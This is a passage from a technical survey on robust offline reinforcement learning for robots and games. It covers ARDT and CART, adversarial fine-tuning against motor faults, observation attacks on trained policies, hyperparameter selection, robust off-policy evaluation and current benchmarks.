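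The engineers could instead condition the Decision Transformer on a return of 1, which works here because only holding has ever earned 1. The same target fails in the gambling task if an opponent picks the outcomes. The model still takes the second gamble a third of the time, but now loses 6 each time it does, and its return averages −1.33.

Xiaohang Tang and colleagues prove that, in games without chance events, a return-conditioned model reaches its target if the opponent it later faces replies as the recorded opponent did in the runs that reached that target. For a target of 6, this condition holds when the opponent always retreats.

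### Expectile regression

The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) replaces each recorded return with an estimate of the return against the strongest recorded replies. It gets this estimate from expectile regression, which uses the same asymmetric squared error as IQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines the τ-expectile of a random quantity X as the number m that minimizes

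E[ |τ − 1(X < m)| (X − m)² ]

where 1(X < m) is 1 if X is below m and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, this is the mean. With τ = 0.01, values below m count 99 times as heavily as values above it, which pulls m toward the lowest value. With τ = 0.99, m moves toward the highest. As in IQL, the loss contains only recorded values.

In the ring, the 0.01-expectile m for holding satisfies 0.99(m − 1) = 0.01(6 − m), so m = 1.05. For charging, it is 0.11. These values are close to the true worst cases of 1 and 0.

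### Relabeling and training

In a longer game, the opponent's best reply depends on what the robot can do next. ARDT therefore trains two networks, where b is the opponent's action:

q(s, a) ≈ min over recorded b of Q(s, a, b)

Q(s, a, b) ≈ r + max over recorded a′ of q(s′, a′)

The full method runs as follows:

1. Fit both networks to the recorded returns-to-go.
2. Update them in turn, with expectile level 0.01 for q and 0.99 for Q, until the values settle.
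3. Replace every return-to-go in the log by q(sₜ, aₜ).
4. Train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the relabeled runs.
5. At test time, choose a target return and subtract the rewards as they arrive.

After step 3, every charge in the ring log has the label 0.11, including those that earned 6, and every hold has the label 1.05. A target of about 1 now selects holding. Targets above the largest label lie outside the training data, so their effect depends on how the network extrapolates. In the short games below, large targets worked.

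### Replies the log must contain

The second network takes the opponent's action as an input, so the log has to include it. For a disturbed motor, the log needs both the command and the disturbance. Logs from a robot that ran without disturbances or an opponent contain no opponent actions to minimize over.

The labels also depend on how often each reply occurs. An expectile at level 0.01 equals the average return against an opponent that makes the replies below the label 99 times as frequent relative to the others. This reweighting is more than enough to rank the actions correctly when sidesteps make up a third of the replies to a charge. But if sidesteps make up only one in 100, and blocks and retreats share the rest equally, the reweighted opponent sidesteps only half the time. The label for charging then rises to 2.75, above the 1.05 for holding, so the robot charges. With these payoffs,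 the ranking is correct only if sidesteps make up at least about 4 percent of the replies.

A reply that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero, as an unrecorded outcome does in a KL ball. If the data contains no sidesteps, charging gets a label of 5.01. Some earlier methods for offline games lower the value of poorly recorded moves, but Xiaohang Tang and colleagues omit this penalty because its strength is hard to tune.

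### ARDT in games

The first tests used three short games, each with 100,000 recorded runs of random play that covered every possible sequence. Against an optimal opponent, ARDT earned the best achievable worst-case return in all three games when given a large target return. ESPER matched it only in the gambling game, where the safe action also has the highest average return. ARDT's advantage can vanish against a weaker opponent, as in the multi-stage game, where it earned 5.21 and the Decision Transformer 5.19 against an opponent that moved at random a fifth of the time.

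Connect Four is a harder test because a log cannot cover all its positions. The learner moves first and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The recorded players chose the best move with a fixed probability and a random move otherwise. When the logs came from weak players whose opponents had a probability of 0.1 to 0.5, ARDT did better than the Decision Transformer against a test opponent with a probability of 0.5. Its lead was clearest when the test opponent was stronger than the recorded one.

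A second log mixed near-random games with games between players that were both 90 percent optimal:

| Test opponent | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent optimal | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50 percent optimal | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70 percent optimal | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| Perfect | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT's lead is largest at 70 percent. It lost every game against the perfect opponent, the only one stronger than any in this log, although the first player can force a win on a standard board. Lowering the expectile level from 0.5 at first improved play against the half-random opponent, but at 0.01 the policy became too cautious.

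### ARDT on simulated robots

For the robot tests, an adversary's command is blended with the policy's, as in the noisy action-robust process. The logs contain runs of policies and adversaries that had trained against each other online, without the low-scoring runs, plus varying amounts of partly random behavior. Xiaohang Tang and colleagues then tested each policy against eight adversaries trained online and reported the worst return. Averaged over three logs per robot, the results were:

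| Robot | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 247 | 78 | 431 |
| Walker2d | 411 | 437 | 469 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,379 | 1,706 | 1,623 |

ARDT was best on five of the nine logs, including all three for Hopper. Some of these leads are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the Hopper log with the most random behavior, ARDT scored 332 (standard deviation 187) and the Decision Transformer scored 299 (standard deviation 320). When the transformers also received the adversary's past actions as input, ARDT was best on only three logs.

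Even the best Hopper result is low compared with the more than 3,000 that a good policy earns on an undisturbed robot. One reason may be that the worst-case values did not reach the early steps. These values move backward through a run as training proceeds, and 50 rounds are too few to carry them back to the start of runs of up to 1,000 steps. Xiaohang Tang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that partial propagation already helps.

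The ARDT paper also tests every method with the same set of target returns and reports the best result. Choosing a target return this way requires a test environment with adversaries. The paper compares ARDT only with other return-conditioned methods, so its experiments do not show how ARDT compares with robust fitted Q-iteration.

### When chance looks like skill

ARDT's second network takes a high expectile, which approximates a maximum, over the outcomes that follow a pair of moves. In a deterministic game, only the robot's next action varies, so the maximum is justified. If the next state is random, the expectile also treats the luckiest state as though the robot could choose it.

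Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, give an example with three first actions. Two always give a return of 8. After the third, the opponent has two replies. One leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the robot can get at most 5, and with probability 0.1 to a state where it can get 15. The other always leads to the state with 15. A competent opponent picks the first reply, so the third action is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. With uniformly random data and its usual expectile levels, ARDT gives the third action a label of about 12.4 and therefore prefers it to the other two.

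Their method, the Conservative Adversarially Robust Transformer (CART), adds a state-value network to separate the robot's choices from chance:

- V(s′) is a high expectile of q(s′, a′) over the robot's recorded actions.
- Q(s, a, b) is an ordinary least-squares fit to r + V(s′), so it averages over chance.
- q(s, a) is a low expectile of Q(s, a, b) over the opponent's recorded replies.

In the example, V is about 5 in one state and 15 in the other. The least-squares fit gives about 6 for the first reply, and CART takes an action worth 8.

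Tang, Cheng and Kumar tested CART on small artificial games of two or three stages, again with 100,000 random runs that covered every sequence. CART had the highest worst-case return against an optimal opponent and, averaged over five games, the least variation. They did not test it on Connect Four or robots, where the logged data would miss many replies. CART assumes that chance events keep their recorded probabilities, so it does not protect against changed physics.

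ARDT can still perform well when outcomes are random. Xiaohang Tang and colleagues tested a version of their first game in which the robust action leads to the worse branch with probability 0.1, and ARDT earned 0.90, compared with 0.49 for the Decision Transformer. Its problems with randomness arise when a rare event leads to a much better state than the robot could otherwise expect.

### Offline policies with faulty motors

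Most robot logs contain no adversary. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* measures how well ordinary offline policies perform under motor faults absent from their training data. It uses the multiplicative torque faults described earlier, with δ between −0.3 and 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and between −0.5 and 0.5 for Ant, a four-legged robot. The fault stays the same for a whole run.

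The study searches for the worst fault using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate faults, combines them into new ones, and retains those that lower the policy's return most. The search requires only test runs of a finished policy. The table shows average returns for three offline methods (BCQ, IQL and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to TD3) and three online ones. Each cell gives the return without a fault, then with the worst fault found.

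| Robot | Online training | Offline, expert log | Offline, medium log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,039 / 426 | 2,533 / 376 | 1,733 / 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,187 / 4,180 | 10,814 / 595 | 5,536 / 3,281 |
| Ant | 5,641 / 1,427 | 4,467 / −1,280 | 3,980 / 1,711 |

The study attributes the weakness to offline training. But on Hopper, online policies fail almost as badly, and on Ant, offline policies trained on the medium log do slightly better than online ones under the worst fault. The study attributes the medium logs' advantage to their wider coverage of states and actions. These logs also come from less skilled policies, though, and a slower gait may tolerate a wrong torque better; the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

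The study then tried adding the faults to the expert log by multiplying the recorded actions by 1 + δ and leaving the next states and rewards unchanged. Random faults made little consistent difference. Adversarial faults ruined the policies even on robots without faults, where HalfCheetah's average fell from 10,814 to 857.

The edited records are false. Suppose a command of 0.5 moved the knee to 20 degrees. Editing the log for a motor at 80% strength changes the command to 0.4 but leaves the recorded knee position at 20 degrees. The policy learns to command 0.4, when the weak motor needs 0.625 to reach that position. For a known fault, dividing the original command by 0.8 would give a true record, because the weak motor would then deliver the original torque. This works only if the corrected command stays within the motor's limits and the reward depends on the executed torque. The study did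 not test this correction, and it does not solve unknown faults, where the right correction differs from case to case.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

Ayabe and colleagues train a policy with TD3+BC on a clean expert log, then search for the faults that reduce its performance most. They then fine-tune the policy while applying one of these faults with a fixed probability, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for HalfCheetah and Ant. They drop the imitation penalty during fine-tuning because keeping it slowed learning and slightly lowered the final scores.

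The table shows scores after a million steps of fine-tuning, first without a fault and then with adversarial faults. An expert scores 100 when the robot has no fault.

| Robot | Offline only | Online from scratch, with faults | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 / 13.7 | 80.9 / 57.0 | 88.5 / 16.7 | 84.3 / 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 12.1 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 89.7 / 55.3 |
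| Ant | 119.9 / −21.0 | 34.4 / 24.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Extra training without faults barely helps Hopper, so its gain comes from training with them. Training with random faults also helps somewhat, raising the adversarial scores to 57.4 for Hopper, 51.7 for HalfCheetah and 56.2 for Ant.

These scores probably overstate the fine-tuned policy's worst-case performance. Ayabe and colleagues generated new faults for the tests, but they searched for them using the offline policy, from before fine-tuning. They therefore tested both policies on faults chosen to make the offline policy fail. A new search against the fine-tuned policy could find faults that lower its score further.

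A variant raises the probability of a fault during training when the policy's smoothed score improves and lowers it when the score drops. Each change is proportional to the change in score, so the probability follows the current score except when it reaches 0 or 1. After three million steps, this schedule gave adversarial scores of 81.5, 75.1 and 118.5 for the three robots. A steadily rising probability gave similar adversarial scores, but it lowered Hopper's score without faults to 76.5, compared with 97.5 for the adaptive schedule. The approach also worked after pretraining with IQL, though Hopper's score without faults then fell from 107.6 to 73.6.

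The policies learn to handle the kind of fault they are trained on. Ayabe and colleagues also tested an attack that chooses a new δ at every step. The offline Ant policy scored 72.1 under this attack. Three million steps of training with constant faults lowered the score to 49.6, whereas training with step-by-step attacks raised it to 97.1. The choice of faults for fine-tuning therefore depends on whether engineers expect a worn motor or rapidly changing interference. Ayabe and colleagues did not cover delays or motors that reach their torque limit.

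### Data and interaction required

| Approach | What the log must contain | New interaction | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDT | Opponent's actions, with strong replies to each relevant action | None for training, but test runs if used to choose the target | Recorded replies in deterministic games |
| CART | The same, with enough repetitions to average over chance | The same | Recorded replies, with chance as recorded |
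| Ordinary offline training on a varied log | Many different states and actions | None | Depends on the log |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Clean runs | One to three million steps with faults, plus the search for faults | The kind of fault practiced |

At 50 commands per second, a million steps take about five and a half hours, not counting the time to pick the robot up after falls. The search for faults takes more time. With the settings of the earlier evaluation study, it tests 45 candidates in each of 30 generations for Hopper, with several runs per candidate. That many deliberate failures could damage a real robot, so fine-tuning is mainly an option for engineers with a good simulator. Those who have only a log with no opponent in it can still use robust fitted Q-iteration, which tolerated randomly perturbed actions on CartPole.

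## Testing the trained policy

A robustness test runs the trained policy while something is wrong with the robot, its sensors or its opponent. Engineers can make almost any policy look robust by testing only mild disturbances, or by using the test results to choose the policy's settings. They therefore have to decide several things about the test before training.

### A test procedure

1. Before training, list the disturbances the robot may meet, with the largest expected strength of each in physical units.
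2. Set some of them aside for the final test, and use only the others for tuning.
3. Run the finished policy at a range of strengths for each disturbance, from zero to somewhat beyond the largest expected value.
4. Test the most plausible combinations.
5. Repeat the tests with several independently trained policies.
6. Report the return without a disturbance, the return at every strength, the lowest return found and the variation between training runs.

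Writing the list of test faults early keeps engineers from dropping the ones their policy handles badly. They can also note which faults lie inside the uncertainty set, because good results on faults outside it do not confirm the guarantee.

Suppose the engineers choose a radius by testing with changed friction and damping, and save changed stiffness and a weak motor for a later test. If the policy does well only with the first two, the radius suits those faults, and there is little reason to expect it to suit others.

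In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests with a disturbance during both training and testing from tests with one only during testing. A policy trained on logs from an undamaged robot should be tested the second way. On HalfCheetah, the return of PPO, a standard online method, fell fastest when training had not included the disturbance.

Two disturbances that are harmless alone can cause a failure together. Suppose a robot normally leans up to 8 degrees and falls if it leans more than 12. Stiff joints add 3 degrees and a biased sensor adds 2, so the robot stays upright with either disturbance but falls with both. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since four disturbances at five strengths each give 625 combinations. Testing each pair at its largest expected strengths takes only six tests.

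Engineers will install a single trained policy, so they need to know how much policies trained by the same method differ. Ayabe and colleagues report a score of 83.5 ± 0.8 for their fine-tuned Hopper policies under adversarial faults, where 0.8 is the standard error over 500 episodes from five training runs. This calculation treats the episodes as independent, but a policy's flaws affect all of its episodes. If the average scores of the five policies had a standard deviation of 10, the standard error for the method would be about 4.5 (10/√5), however many episodes each policy ran.

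### Percentage losses

The share of its return that a policy loses under a disturbance, which Qiao and colleagues use to judge DROCO, can flatter a policy that was weak to begin with. Ayabe and colleagues' scores for HalfCheetah with adversarial motor faults show the problem:

| Policy | Score without faults | Score with faults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained online from scratch, with faults | 34.2 | 27.6 | 19 percent |
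| Pretrained offline, then fine-tuned with faults | 89.7 | 55.3 | 38 percent |

The fine-tuned policy loses twice as large a share, yet it earns twice as much on the faulty robot.

The percentage drop in return also depends on where the reward scale starts. A drop from 5,000 to 2,500 is 50 percent. If every run lasts 1,000 steps, adding a reward of 1 at each step does not change which policy is better, but the returns become 6,000 and 3,500, a drop of 42 percent. Engineers should therefore compare the returns themselves at every perturbation strength.

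### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise is a weak test of a policy's response to wrong readings. Nakanishi and colleagues trained policies online and then attacked their observations. The table gives average returns on HalfCheetah, where each normalized coordinate could be wrong by up to 0.15. Robust-SAC adds a smoothing penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC). VALT-SOFT, their method, uses the softened worst-case target and, in this table, also the smoothing penalty.

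| Attack | Access the attacker needs | SAC | Robust-SAC | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,985 | 6,350 | 5,881 |
| Uniform noise | The sensor readings | 6,411 | 6,127 | 5,798 |
| Action difference | The policy network | 3,288 | 5,837 | 5,448 |
| Minimum Q | The policy network and the Q-function from training | 3,424 | 2,601 | 4,480 |
| RobustSarsa | The policy network, and runs of the policy to fit a separate Q-function | 4,215 | 3,183 | 5,434 |
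| PA-AD, learned | The policy network and many runs of the policy | 1,757 | 3,481 | 4,449 |
| SA-RL, learned | Many runs of the policy | −51 | 2,026 | 3,584 |

Ordinary SAC still has the highest return of the three under uniform noise, but its return drops to zero under the SA-RL attack, even though the errors are no larger.

Random errors do less harm than an attacker's because they mostly cancel. If a motor command responds equally to errors in all 17 coordinates of HalfCheetah's state, uniform random errors typically shift it by about a seventh of the largest possible amount. Random errors also tend to cancel over successive steps, whereas an attacker can push the command in the same direction every time.

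The action-difference, minimum-Q and RobustSarsa attacks are heuristic. At each step, they search for the reading that scores worst by a fixed rule, such as the largest change in the policy's action. The size of that change is an unreliable measure of harm, since a small change may start a fall that a large one would not. The minimum-Q attack considers long-term value, but an ordinary Q-function estimates that value as if later readings will be correct, so the attack does not plan a sequence of false readings.

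A learned attack uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chooses the policy's readings. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a false reading, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. It can therefore choose a reading that has little immediate effect but leads to a fall later. SA-RL learns to choose the readings directly. PA-AD learns which way to push the policy's action, then uses the policy network to calculate a reading that pushes it that way.

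A learned attack can fail because the attacker trained badly, which makes the policy look safer than it is. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues tested a policy trained with PPO and a smoothing penalty. Its return was at least 4,097 under every heuristic attack and at least 3,967 against attackers trained with PPO, but attackers trained with SAC reduced it to 293 and 281.

Learned attacks are not always the strongest. Another version of Nakanishi and colleagues' method had its lowest HalfCheetah return, 4,647, under the minimum-Q attack. They observe that this attack is especially effective against policies trained with an adversary. One likely reason is that such a policy's Q-function already accounts for future attacks, which makes it a better guide for an attacker. Engineers should therefore run several attacks on each policy and report the lowest return, which is still only an upper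 bound on the policy's worst-case return.

On some tasks, attacks of the usual strength lower returns only slightly. On Hopper, with errors of up to 0.075, ordinary SAC earned 3,199 without an attack and 2,979 under the worst one.

Offline policies also score much higher with random motor faults than with adversarial ones. Ayabe and colleagues' offline policies averaged 62.9 on Hopper, 75.0 on HalfCheetah and 86.6 on Ant with random faults, but scored 13.7 or less with adversarial faults of the same maximum size.

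A strong attack is relevant only if something could produce it. Suppose the HalfCheetah engineers care about average return and expect either clean readings or an SA-RL attack in each run. Based on the table, VALT-SOFT has a higher average return than SAC only if the attack occurs in more than 58 percent of runs. If a single fall can destroy the robot, average return is the wrong measure, and protection may be worthwhile even against a rare attack.

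### Choosing settings without a test environment

Panaganti and colleagues' search for the best radius in a perturbed simulator uses information that the log does not contain. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to offline research in general. Running a policy in the environment for each hyperparameter setting breaks the offline assumption and is often infeasible. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) says that most papers on offline learning nevertheless report results for the best settings.

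Searching over radii can also inflate the reported score. Suppose five radii all give policies with a true average return of 3,000, and the measured return has a standard deviation of 300 between training runs. If engineers train one policy per radius and report the best, its score will average about 3,350. An equally good method with nothing to tune will average 3,000. To avoid this, engineers can retrain with new random seeds at the chosen radius and report only the new results.

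A robust policy's own value estimates don't help in choosing the radius of the uncertainty set. A larger set gives the opponent more options, so the worst-case value can only fall or stay the same, and choosing the highest estimate favors the smallest radius. The offline rule that Rigter and colleagues used for RAMBO would instead tend to favor the largest radius, because it minimizes the average Q-value at the end of training plus the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations.

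A simulator that was not used in training can estimate a policy's return under any fault it represents. These estimates need not be exact if they rank policies correctly. Engineers can check the simulator against the log by starting it in recorded states, applying the recorded commands and comparing the resulting states with the recorded ones. But agreement with logs from a robot without faults does not show that the simulator models stiff joints accurately.

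Engineers without such a simulator can use off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from logged data that other policies may have produced. One method, fitted Q-evaluation, works like fitted Q-iteration but replaces the maximum Q-value over next actions with the Q-value of the action the evaluated policy would take.

This creates a new selection problem, because the evaluation method also has settings to choose. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it a chicken-and-egg situation. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) says there is no apparent reason why the new problem should be easier than offline learning.

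Zhang and Jiang instead build on BVFT, a procedure for choosing among value functions, to select policies without adding hyperparameters. Their method worked on tasks with discrete actions, such as Atari games. With continuous actions, inaccurate Q-functions made it less reliable, so they combined it with off-policy evaluation. Paine and colleagues are more optimistic about the ordinary approach of ranking policies by estimated Q-values. When they carefully controlled the learning algorithm and how they estimated Q-values, they could rank policies reliably and choose ones close to the best.

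Even a perfect ranking of this kind applies only to the nominal robot. In the earlier example, off-policy evaluation would rank the long stride above the short step, although the stride is worse on the stiff robot. Off-policy evaluation can still estimate how much each radius reduces nominal return, so engineers can rule out radii that reduce it too much.

### Off-policy evaluation under changed dynamics

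Robust off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's worst-case return from nominal data. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let each transition probability change by at most a factor Λ. If P is the nominal model and U the changed one, then

1/Λ ≤ U(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ≤ Λ

With Λ = 1, this is ordinary off-policy evaluation. For larger values, the worst-case next-state value is

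(1/Λ) E[V(s′)] + (1 − 1/Λ) L

where L is the average of the lowest 1/(Λ + 1) share of next-state values under the nominal model. Suppose again that a command leaves the robot upright, stumbling or fallen, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values 10, 6 and 0. With Λ = 2, the lowest third of outcomes averages 4.6, so the worst case is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 6.4. In this worst case, falls and stumbles are both twice as likely as before.

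The method gives a more useful comparison when applied to the stride and the step. Stiff joints raise the stride's chance of a fall from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5. With Λ = 2.5, the worst-case values are 5 for the stride and 7 for the step, so the engineers would correctly choose the step. They would choose it for any Λ above 1.5, so they do not need to know the exact change.

The value of 7 is still too high, because the step earns only 6.3 on the stiff robot. As with a KL set, a fall that never occurs in the nominal model remains impossible. For the same reason, the worst case in a deterministic simulator equals the nominal value at any Λ. No finite Λ covers a shifted Gaussian, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails. For the stiff knee, which moved by half a standard deviation, Λ must be about 3.1 even to cover outcomes within two standard deviations of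 the nominal mean.

The estimate combines the worst-case Q-function, the threshold that separates the lowest outcomes from the rest, and how often the policy visits each state under the worst model. Moderate errors in these three quantities have little effect on the final estimate in large samples, so Bennett and colleagues can give confidence intervals. If some of the quantities are wrong even with unlimited data, the bounds can still be valid but wider than necessary.

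As in the plank example, the log needs good coverage even if the evaluated policy produced it. Bennett and colleagues checked the method in numerical simulations. The method does not choose Λ, so engineers have to set it from knowledge of the hardware. To compare policies trained with different radii, they should evaluate every policy with the same Λ.

### Baselines for the robust objective

A higher return under perturbation does not show that the robust objective caused it. Robust methods often change several things at once, so engineers need baselines that isolate them:

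| Baseline | Likely source of the gain if the baseline does equally well |
|---|---|
| The same algorithm without the robust target | Other parts of the algorithm |
| The ordinary algorithm with a lower discount factor | A shorter planning horizon |
| The ordinary algorithm with stronger conservatism | Better handling of missing data |
| The ordinary algorithm with plain smoothing | A policy that reacts less to small changes in its input |

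For robust fitted Q-iteration with a total variation set, the first discount to try is γ(1 − ρ). Every baseline needs the same data and as many tuning attempts as the robust method.

Nakanishi and colleagues' smoothing-only baseline helps separate the effect of VALT-SOFT's worst-case target from that of smoothing. On HalfCheetah, smoothing alone gives a higher return than VALT-SOFT under uniform noise and the action-difference attack. VALT-SOFT does better under the other attacks, and its lowest return is 3,584, compared with 2,026 for smoothing alone, so the worst-case target appears to help beyond smoothing. On Hopper, neither addition makes a clear difference to the lowest return, which is 2,986 for VALT-SOFT, 2,947 for smoothing alone and 2,979 for ordinary SAC.

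### Current benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* provides more than 60 tasks, including simulated walking robots, robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents. Users can disturb the observed state or reward, the action, or the environment. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, or they can change the robot's body or surroundings. They can occur at every step or only occasionally, and users can combine several.

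One way to test a policy is to feed it false readings chosen by a large language model. On Ant, this reduced PPO's return more than uniform noise did, and attacks every 100 steps reduced it more than attacks every 500 steps.

Gu and colleagues compare algorithms that train online, so their results cannot be used to rank offline methods. Offline researchers can test on the same tasks but have to supply their own logged data. Gu and colleagues usually report performance in a given test environment, and mention the worst case over several environments as an alternative measure.

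*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares offline methods directly. Its library of 17 robust algorithms includes robust fitted Q-iteration, RORL and RAMBO, and the ordinary offline methods it compares them with include IQL and TD3+BC. The tests cover 273 perturbation settings and include delays and changes in the meaning of visual cues as well as the usual disturbances.

On average, the robust methods did better than the ordinary ones, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The gains were smaller for offline methods than for online ones. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Engineers who expect stiff joints should therefore not rule out RORL just because it was designed for sensor errors, and they should test robust fitted Q-iteration before relying on it for changed dynamics.

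These averages do not isolate the effect of the robust objective. RORL builds on SAC, for example, so comparing it with IQL also reflects differences between SAC and IQL. Some of the methods tested are adaptations, including an offline version of one that originally trained an observation adversary online, so their scores may not carry over to the original methods.

### Real logs and physical systems

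Few tests go beyond simulation. One exception is *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. Its models choose between a low and a high number of ads for each user session, and the reward combines ad revenue and user engagement. Users' behavior changes over time, so the engineers evaluate the models on logs from different weeks.

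The measure is the area under a curve of revenue gained against engagement lost. It is larger when the model identifies sessions where more ads bring in much revenue with little loss of engagement. The robust model scored 5 percent higher than the same kind of network without the robust objective, and 25 percent higher than a causal model. The non-robust network is the first baseline in the table above, tested here on real data that had shifted. However, the measure evaluates how well the model ranks sessions, not the long-term return of a policy.

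Liu and colleagues report that live tests after deployment showed a double-digit percentage improvement in the trade-off between engagement and ads. This gain is for the whole framework, so it is not evidence that the robust objective itself helped. Their non-robust offline method had already improved the offline measure by more than 80 percent over the best causal model in production.

Robot engineers can use a similar split if their logs cover a long enough period. They can train a policy on the early months and apply ordinary off-policy evaluation to records made after the joints have worn. This estimates the policy's return under a real change in dynamics without running it, provided the later records cover the actions it would take.

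The main published experiments with robust fitted Q-iteration, DR-SAC, DROCO, RORL, DMBP and ARDT used simulated tasks or games, so they do not show how much these methods help on a physical robot. Engineers can test this by creating reversible faults, such as limiting a motor to 80% of its torque in software, adding two degrees to the tilt reading, or attaching a weight.

Physical tests need many runs. If a robot completes 30 independent runs without falling, its chance of falling in any one run could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Reliably distinguishing a policy that falls in 10 percent of runs from one that falls in 20 percent takes about 200 runs of each policy.
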